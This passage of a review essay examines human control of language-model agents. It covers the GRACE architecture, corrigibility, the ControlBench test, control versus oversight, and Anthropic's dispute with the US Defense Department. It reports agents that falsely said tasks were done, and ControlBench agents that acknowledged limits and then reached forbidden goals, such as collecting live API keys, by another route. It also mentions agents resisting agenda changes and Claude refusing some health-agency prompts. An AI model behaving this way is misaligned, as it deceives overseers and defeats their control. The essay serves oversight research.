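For internal containment, Baum and colleagues point to an architecture called GRACE. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object that most AI agents mix the pursuit of a goal and the moral limits on it in a single opaque decision process, so nobody can inspect or challenge the moral part separately. GRACE splits the process into three modules. A Moral Module uses explicit logical rules to work out which types of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which can contain a language model, picks the most useful action of those types. A Guard checks that action before the system carries it out. A Moral Advisor outside the system, either a person or a committee, corrects the system's mistakes and gives reasons.

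Jahn and colleagues work through a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, with the second taking priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant cannot alert anyone without revealing where he is, so it does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied in this case.

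The patient later sends a similar message with a request not to intervene. The new rule overrides privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the risk or respecting his request, and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. If that module proposes calling a number that does not belong to an emergency service, the Guard can block the call.

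With explicit rules, an overseer can see exactly why the assistant in the example failed the first time and can correct that one point. In the hardest case, however, the rules don't settle the choice, and it falls to the language model, the part of the system that GRACE was meant to make less opaque. A developer could add an escalation trigger for unresolved conflicts, as a normative agenda would, but a patient in danger may not have time to wait for an answer.

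GRACE remains largely untested. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) developed an earlier version for agents that learn by trial and error. There are now two proof-of-concept implementations, one for such agents and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are still building the full system. They plan to measure how much the moral limits reduce performance, how reliably the agent keeps to them in new situations, and whether real overseers can give it useful advice.

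### Corrigibility is missing

Baum and colleagues include a fair amount of alignment research among their 83 references. They cite Gabriel's 2020 article on what AI should be aligned with, and a later one in which Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that the principles should come from fair public processes. They also cite Baum's taxonomy, GRACE, and a 2026 position paper in which Li, Feng and Sun argue for making controllability a design goal alongside alignment. The Delft group engaged with alignment much less in its 2022 article, where it presented value alignment as one of several ways to improve a machine's representation of people.

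Baum and colleagues do not mention corrigibility in their text or references. The omission matters because their cycle of specification, runtime and inspection works only if the agent accepts correction. They require that a revised agenda reach the agent reliably, and they treat this as a matter of good design. They recognise that an agent's tendencies may diverge from its agenda, but they do not discuss an agent that has a reason to keep its old agenda, the case Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015.

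Inspection is just as vulnerable, since the group leader can only learn from records that are true. Baum and colleagues single out a failure that Shapira and colleagues found in their test of email agents, in which agents reported a task as complete when it was not. Such a report defeats inspection even if the agent did not intend to deceive. Soares and colleagues had asked that an agent not deceive its programmers and that it preserve their ability to correct it. Those requirements would fit naturally into the account as conditions on the agent, alongside the existing conditions on the system's design.

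### Whose reasons does the agent track?

Tracking can help show who is responsible only if the reasons a system follows belong to someone in particular. Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks systems should track normative reasons, but he saw a difficulty for this view, because on many moral theories those reasons are the same for everyone. Suppose the secretary agent keeps a manuscript confidential because a leak would do harm. If the prospect of harm gives everyone a reason to prevent the leak, the agent is following the vendor's reason and any passer-by's as well as the group leader's, so its behaviour does not identify her as the person in control.

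Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda come from social roles. They rely on the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who argued that a role such as parent or citizen brings obligations that its holder did not choose one by one. The group leader has a duty to mentor these students because she is their supervisor, and a duty of confidentiality because she belongs to this institution. Even if everyone has some reason to respect confidences, hers is in the agenda because of her position. The reasons are therefore hers, and following them ties the agent to her.

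They accept that the reply limits their theory to cases where somebody holds such a role. They may also concede more to Veluwenkamp than they acknowledge. If two people led the group jointly and had identical duties, an agent that followed one leader's reasons would behave exactly like an agent that followed the other's, so observing its behaviour could not show which leader was in control. To find out, one would have to ask who wrote the agenda and who was supposed to inspect the results. Responsibility is therefore assigned by the roles, and tracking shows only that the agent is serving those roles.

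Roles also conflict. A student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, and the group leader has duties to both. Her roles determine much of her agenda in advance, but not which duty comes first.

### Who has to answer

Baum and colleagues base the group leader's responsibility on what her role required her to guard against, not on whether she could foresee a particular message. She meets that obligation by writing, inspecting and revising the agenda in earnest. If harm occurs anyway, she is still "answerable", meaning that the people affected can demand an explanation from her. A neglected student may demand one even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his request.

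She can answer without admitting guilt. She may justify the refusals by showing that they were right, or concede that the agenda was flawed but explain why she could not reasonably have known. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither.

This kind of answerability is called strict, a term borrowed from law, because it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, which rules out unforeseeable harm. Kiener responds that people also have earlier opportunities to avoid harm. Someone who could take precautions against a type of harm had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, even if she could not have foreseen this instance. Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque rested on consent alone, but here the group leader also influences the agent through the agenda.

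When something has gone wrong in the process itself, the account distinguishes four failures.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out or misstates something her role required | The principal |
| Translation | The system cannot turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not act as the agenda requires | The provider |
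| Inspection | Nobody properly checks the agent's conduct against the agenda | The principal, or the provider if the records are unusable |

If the group leader never mentioned mentoring, the neglect of her students began with a specification failure. If she gave it priority and the agent ignored her, it was a compliance failure. In that case, she and the provider both still owe the students an explanation. Baum and colleagues insist that each owes a full answer, so the likely problem is too many responsible parties rather than too few. The European Union's AI Act splits the work similarly for high-risk systems, requiring providers to design them for human oversight and the organisations that use them to assign competent people to carry it out.

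Whether this closes the gap that Matthias described depends on what responsibility is meant to provide. It guarantees that somebody must explain what happened, but it does not settle who pays compensation. A student may also find little comfort in hearing that his supervisor took every reasonable precaution.

### Control on paper

The most serious objection that Baum and colleagues raise against their own method is that it could create an illusion of control. A company could produce agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions to satisfy a regulator and still run its agents exactly as before. They reply that their requirements make this pretence easier to recognise, since a flat list of rules is visibly not a structure of reasons and a filed log is not an inspection. They do not claim that the requirements prevent it, and recognising it still takes an outsider with enough access and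 time.

Luck raises another problem. Two group leaders may write equally careful agendas, but one may happen to leave out a consideration that becomes important when next month's mail arrives. Under this account, both are answerable whatever happens, so luck affects what kind of explanation they must give but not whether they must give one.

The method also requires someone to keep reading records and revising the agenda, and Baum and colleagues say that a deployment will fail if the person doing this has no support. That person's employer or funder may dictate part of what she writes. The students need recognised standing and resources before they can contest anything. The analysis of responsibility covers only a single human principal, so it does not yet apply to agents that negotiate with each other or to a principal that is a company.

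The account is a philosophical specification and includes no experiments with agents or users. Its authors think current agents probably do not meet its requirements, partly because of the failures that Shapira and colleagues recorded. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and cannot yet have it, people should wait to deploy them.

### What a test of tracking would look like

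On Baum and colleagues' account, an agent tracks an agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes. They do not turn this definition into an experiment, but a fairly clear way to test it would be to write two agendas that differ in a single norm, hold everything else fixed, and compare what the agent does.

Take the norm that students' requests for supervision have priority. The tester prepares a set of simulated weeks, each with its own mail and calendar, and runs the same agent through every week with the norm and without it. The runs must last whole weeks because the neglect appears only in the pattern. They also need repeating, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the agent accepts the following shares of short-notice requests (the figures are invented):

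| Sender | Norm in the agenda | Norm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Student in the group | 80% | 30% |
| Anyone else | 28% | 30% |

Comparing the columns shows whether the agent follows the norm. Removing it lowers acceptance for students by 50 points and hardly affects anyone else. Comparing the rows in the first column shows whether the agent follows the facts, because there the norm stays the same and only the sender differs. These are the two relations that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required for tracking. A single figure can combine them:

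(80 − 30) − (28 − 30) = 52 percentage points

The small drop for other people is not a defect, because an hour given to a student is not available to a journalist. The tester should also check that behaviour unrelated to the norm, such as the handling of manuscripts, stays the same.

Varied cases matter as much as the comparison. An agent might have learned to react to the word "student", as the snow detector reacted to snow. It would then welcome a salesman offering software for students and turn away a doctoral candidate who wrote only that she was stuck on chapter three. The mail should include both kinds of message, as well as exceptions, such as a student's request that a good agent would refuse because it clashes with a funder's deadline that the agenda puts first. Tidy examples would probably make the agent look better than it is. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Daniel Kilov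 and colleagues in which language models did well on prepackaged moral vignettes but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features in noisier material.

A good result would show that the agent follows the agenda, but not that the agenda is right. If the group leader had forgotten to include mentoring, an agent could track every norm she wrote and still neglect her students. The test also needs a correct answer for each case, and some cases may not have one. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that it makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve. If the relevant reasons do not settle whether a student or a funder should come first, a tester cannot mark either choice as a failure to track them.

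The figures also would not show why the agent behaved well. It might be disposed to give students priority, or a guard might have blocked every refusal. This makes no difference to the Delft theory, which treats tracking as a property of the whole arrangement. An alignment researcher would want to repeat the test with the guard switched off. She would also want to know whether the agent would behave the same way if it had more power, or if it could gain something by resisting a change to its agenda. An ordinary week of mail would not reveal this.

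Tracing needs separate evidence. One could ask the group leader to predict what the agent will do in new cases, and ask whether she accepts that her students may hold her accountable for what it does. Someone would still have to decide how accurate her predictions must be, just as someone must decide whether 52 points is enough.

### From battlefields to philosophy papers

Other writers have applied human control theory to language models in less detail or for different purposes. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers military uses and is more pessimistic than Baum and colleagues. Armed forces are introducing language-model agents to analyze intelligence, combine data from many sources and manage battles. She argues that these agents pose a distinctive risk to human judgment in the use of force, and that it may be impossible to reduce that risk enough.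 If she is right, a commander could keep the formal power to approve an attack without exercising the judgment that approval is supposed to provide.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) review human control across AI in general and recommend matching the level of control to the risk. An AI system could decide routine matters alone, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision when the risk is high. This is a sensible starting point for a surgical robot or a content filter, but it works poorly for the secretary agent, because each of its refusals is a routine matter. The agent would probably have full autonomy over these refusals, even though together they amounted to neglect.

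*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the Delft theory's two conditions to scientists who rely on machine learning. Its version of tracing requires that researchers can understand, by the standards of their own discipline, how a system behaves. This keeps the theory's demand for understanding but moves away from its concern with moral responsibility for harm.

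Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, wants philosophers who write with language models to document how they did it. Tracing is the main condition here, and it requires that the author understand the text and endorse it as their own. Loi proposes five documents: a declaration of how the author used AI, an index, an argument that the record is adequate, logs of each substantial revision, and the instructions that guided the drafting. Readers should be able to find where human judgment operated, follow how the ideas developed, and see grounds for believing that the author understood the result. (Loi also speaks of "tracking", but mostly means keeping a record of how research in ethics is changing.)

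Loi tried the method on the paper that proposes it. Language models drafted passages, which he accepted, changed or overrode. The models also drafted much of the documentation under his direction, which weakens it as evidence of what he understood. The public archive leaves out the raw conversations, though he offers them on request. The trial shows that one author can keep such a record, but nobody independent has assessed whether the record serves its purpose. Loi also reports a difficulty he could not resolve. He had approved a reading of Sartre as sound without the specialist knowledge to defend it against an expert, and the tracing condition does not specify how much understanding is enough.

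## Alignment researchers and AI developers turn to human control

While philosophers were applying human control theory to language models, some alignment researchers concluded that people had to be able to stop or redirect a model during use, in addition to training it to behave well. They give much more detail about what the model must do than about what the people in charge of it must know.

### Making agents yield

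*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) argues that AI systems must be controllable as well as aligned. It defines a system as controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it works normally without such signals. The second condition rules out systems that are easy to control only because they do very little.

Li and colleagues distinguish alignment, which shapes what a system usually does, from controllability, which is about whether an authority can still prevail when the usual behaviour is wrong or disputed. This is their reply to the objection that a properly aligned model would obey a stop order, so a failure to stop is just unfinished alignment. The reply answers people who rely on training to make good behaviour more likely, but it is weaker against those who count corrigibility as part of alignment, since a corrigible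 agent is disposed to accept correction. Li and colleagues differ from this second group mainly in where they put the safeguard. They propose a separate layer of software that would check each of the agent's actions before carrying it out and could block, pause or end the task, so stopping the agent would not depend on its cooperation. Nobody has yet built the full design.

Li and colleagues wrote a test called ControlBench to show that current safeguards fall short. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories, including gaining lasting access to a computer system, evading rules and gathering information about internal systems. Each task combines an objective, a control condition such as a stop signal or a limit on permissions, a forbidden behaviour, and a criterion for judging whether the agent carried out that behaviour. Language models generated candidate tasks using known tricks for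 getting round safeguards, and people revised them and selected the final set.

In one task, the agent was asked to write a guide to managing API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach other services. It was told to first collect the company's live keys, supposedly to black them out in screenshots. The agents worked in isolated environments containing fake passwords, and another language model judged the record of each run. An agent could fail even if it eventually refused, for instance if it had already opened the password files.

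All the agents ran on OpenClaw, the program Shapira and colleagues had used, with GPT-5.2 as the language model. Some also had "skills", in this case written safety instructions that were either taken from a public directory or selected automatically for each task. The table shows how often the agents failed.

| Agent | All tasks | Gathering internal information | Gaining lasting access |
|---|---|---|---|
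| OpenClaw alone | 63% | 93% | 75% |
| With public safety skills | 58% | 90% | 71% |
| With automatically selected skills | 59% | 91% | 72% |

Agents often acknowledged a restriction, added a word of caution and then reached the forbidden goal in another way. The written instructions made little difference. Li and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the added skills, but this is uncertain because they gave the plain agent 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, and the others only ten minutes and five retries.

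The results are also weaker evidence about whether an agent can be stopped than the definition suggests. The published examples consist of a harmful request and the steps for carrying it out, and no overseer intervenes partway through. An agent that fails such a task may simply be too obedient to whoever wrote the request. Because every task is high-risk, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score, although it would violate the second half of the definition. A more direct test would start the agent on a long, harmless job, order it to stop at a random moment, and count the actions it took afterwards. Running the same job without the order would show whether the agent still works normally.

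Li and colleagues call for a clear ranking of whose signals take priority, and for logs that allow someone to attribute decisions afterwards. They note that somebody must decide who may interrupt or override a system, but they leave the question open. They don't require the person sending the stop signal to understand the agent or accept responsibility for it. ControlBench therefore measures only ability, out of the ability, authority and responsibility covered by the Delft group's rule. None of the paper's 51 references is about meaningful human control. Its sources on authority over agents are alignment works on interruptible machines, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and "AI control", which aims to keep a model safe even if it is working against its developers.

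### Control before the harm, oversight after it

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on a 2021 framework from the weapons literature by Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum. The framework sorts ways of controlling autonomous weapons by time (before, during or after deployment) and by layer (technical, sociotechnical or governance). Manheim and Homewood use it to distinguish oversight from control, which regulators tend to treat as the same thing.

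Control, in their terms, means technical and operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight means work done after the event, or through policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. Attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses counts as oversight, because finding a weakness doesn't prevent a failure unless someone then applies a control. By these definitions, much of what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight would be control.

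The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the machines if the inspector and the line count as separate systems, but is part of the system's control if they count as one. Manheim and Homewood accept this, and ask managers to document which description they are using and how the arrangement is supposed to work.

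Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge what is allowed while the system is acting. Engineers can set limits for a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise, because they can model the whole mechanism. But nobody can list every situation that a general-purpose agent will meet. A person watching the agent helps only if she understands what she sees and can act before the harm occurs. A programmer who watches a language model change a large old program may have no idea what the change will break.

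Oversight after the event depends on somebody noticing the failure, and it can repair the damage only if the action is reversible. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, but a manager can't undo a leak once a stranger has read the confidential file. Neither control nor later oversight protects the victim when nobody can specify the limits, stop the harm in time or undo it, though a later review may still prevent a repeat or make other companies more careful. Manheim and Homewood warn that control and oversight may not be viable ways to reduce the risk from many proposed autonomous systems.

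They suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure when nothing better exists. In an invented example, a reviewer reads 90 per cent of an agent's messages, spots 80 per cent of the leaks in them, and corrects half of those she spots. The result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so almost two-thirds of the leaks go uncorrected even though she reads nearly all the messages.

This account requires much more of people than ControlBench does. Supervisors must understand the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to change, and they need enough time and attention to use that knowledge. Someone whose job is to approve whatever the computer decides does not meet this standard. The arrangement must also be rechecked when the system's use changes. For example, if a self-driving car's safety plan relies on a passenger who can take the wheel, the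 plan fails once parents start sending their children to school alone in the car.

Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight can make accountability possible, but they treat accountability as outside their subject. They therefore share the tracing condition's requirement of understanding, but not its requirement that the same person recognise that others may hold her to account.

### Control in the engineer's sense

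In engineering, "control" has an older meaning. An engineer measures a system's output and designs a controller that adjusts some input to keep the output near a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) wants alignment researchers to adopt this field's mathematics, because findings about one model are hard to generalise or compare with other work. Perrier also proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to society. Researchers could use it to say where each safeguard acts and whether it interferes with another. For example, badly chosen training data might defeat a good filter on the model's replies.

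One of Perrier's illustrations has a safety layer that edits a model's output. Let y be the output's score for toxicity, y* the target and δ the amount by which editing lowers the score. Editing has a cost, which grows with the square of δ at a rate ρ. In a simplified version with a single reply, the controller minimises

(y − δ − y*)² + ρδ²

and the best correction is δ = (y − y*) / (1 + ρ). If the score is 0.30, the target 0.10 and ρ is 0.25, the correction is 0.20 / 1.25 = 0.16. The edited reply scores 0.14, slightly above the target, because the last bit of improvement would cost more than it is worth. Perrier's full example adds random noise and a second controller for the model's training.

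Perrier's example assumes that the safety score is a weighted sum of the model's parameters plus noise, which is far simpler than any real language model. Critics may object that language models have billions of parameters and behave in ways no such equation captures. Perrier answers that control theory has methods for uncertain systems, and that even an approximate model can help to estimate risk, but this has not yet been shown for language models.

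The equation has no term for who chose the target of 0.10, whether it was a good choice, or who is accountable if a reply at 0.14 harms someone. A thermostat can control a room's temperature even if nobody remembers setting it. The upper layers of the stack include regulation and governance, but Perrier treats them as more places to measure and adjust the system. Even a perfectly regulated machine could therefore fail the tracing condition.

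### What Anthropic's rules ask of Claude and its customers

AI developers have to write rules for both models and customers. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, though Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it finds wrong. This is close to corrigibility, without the requirement to obey every order. Anthropic also states that it is ultimately responsible for Claude, and that businesses that build products on Claude take responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms.

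In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how such rules work in practice (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Training makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, automatic safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy prohibits customers from using Claude for certain purposes.

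Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, has weaker safeguards. Its monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic can enforce its usage policy only through the contract, not by technical means, and does not directly see how the military uses the model. A customer who signs the policy promises not to use Claude in certain ways, but the people using the model may still not understand its weaknesses.

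### The dispute with the Defense Department

In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the second restriction on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and attack targets automatically. He wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Unlike Sparrow's objection about responsibility, Amodei's would no longer apply if the systems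 became reliable and had proper oversight.

The department had said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might disagree because they meant different things by "autonomous", a word that has also caused trouble at the UN weapons talks.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk and accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that such decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of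 use.

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the department's complaint more specific, saying that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. If the call had worked as Michael described, part of the decision would have fallen to someone who knew the model well but might know very little about the battle.

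On 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation was arbitrary. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The case was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

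The rulings concern different ways in which a developer might influence a model. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once the military has installed it. But an installed model keeps its training, so a developer's earlier choices can limit what a customer can do even when nobody at the company intervenes. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought Anthropic had caused the refusals maliciously or even carelessly, and the company helped to fix the problem.

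Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two judges suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of Anthropic might together justify the supply-risk label. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Anthropic with another company would therefore address the distrust but not the unpredictability.

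The tracing condition is hard to meet mainly because the relevant knowledge is divided. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, but it cannot read the military's prompts. The department knows the operations, and it tests each new model with cloud providers before approving it. Those tests could give an officer enough understanding to meet the condition without Anthropic's help, if the results reach the people who use the model and one of them accepts responsibility for the consequences.

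### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US-Israeli war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

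Claude's role is even less certain. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but this does not show that the model was involved in choosing the school. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. His answer is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks the model to do.

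Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst had asked Claude to summarise a file on the building, and that the file was years out of date. If Claude had summarised it faithfully, as the analyst wanted, it would have been intent-aligned, and the children would still have died. A better model might have pointed out the file's age, but someone would have had to read the warning and be able to act on it.

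Amodei's assurance about the final decision doesn't settle the matter either. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many teams working in parallel would have had longer, but how the military divided the work is not publicly known. Still, an officer who approves a target without the time or information to question it is in much the same position as Roff and Moyes's operator at the fire button.

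To satisfy tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system would have had to understand how it combined old and new intelligence, how often it was wrong and what its use at that speed might lead to. That person would also have had to recognise that others could rightly hold her to account for the deaths. Improving Claude's aims could not ensure that such a person existed. She need not have approved the strike herself, and might have been a commander who decided how quickly the staff should work through the list, or an official who accepted the system after testing it.

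Finding out whether she existed requires records of what the system showed its users, who saw the reported warnings and who had the authority to stop the attack. The military holds those records, and Anthropic could not supply them. Manheim and Homewood argue that when oversight comes too late to prevent or repair a harm, much of its remaining value lies in what others can learn from it, which is a strong reason not to let organisations keep accidents secret.
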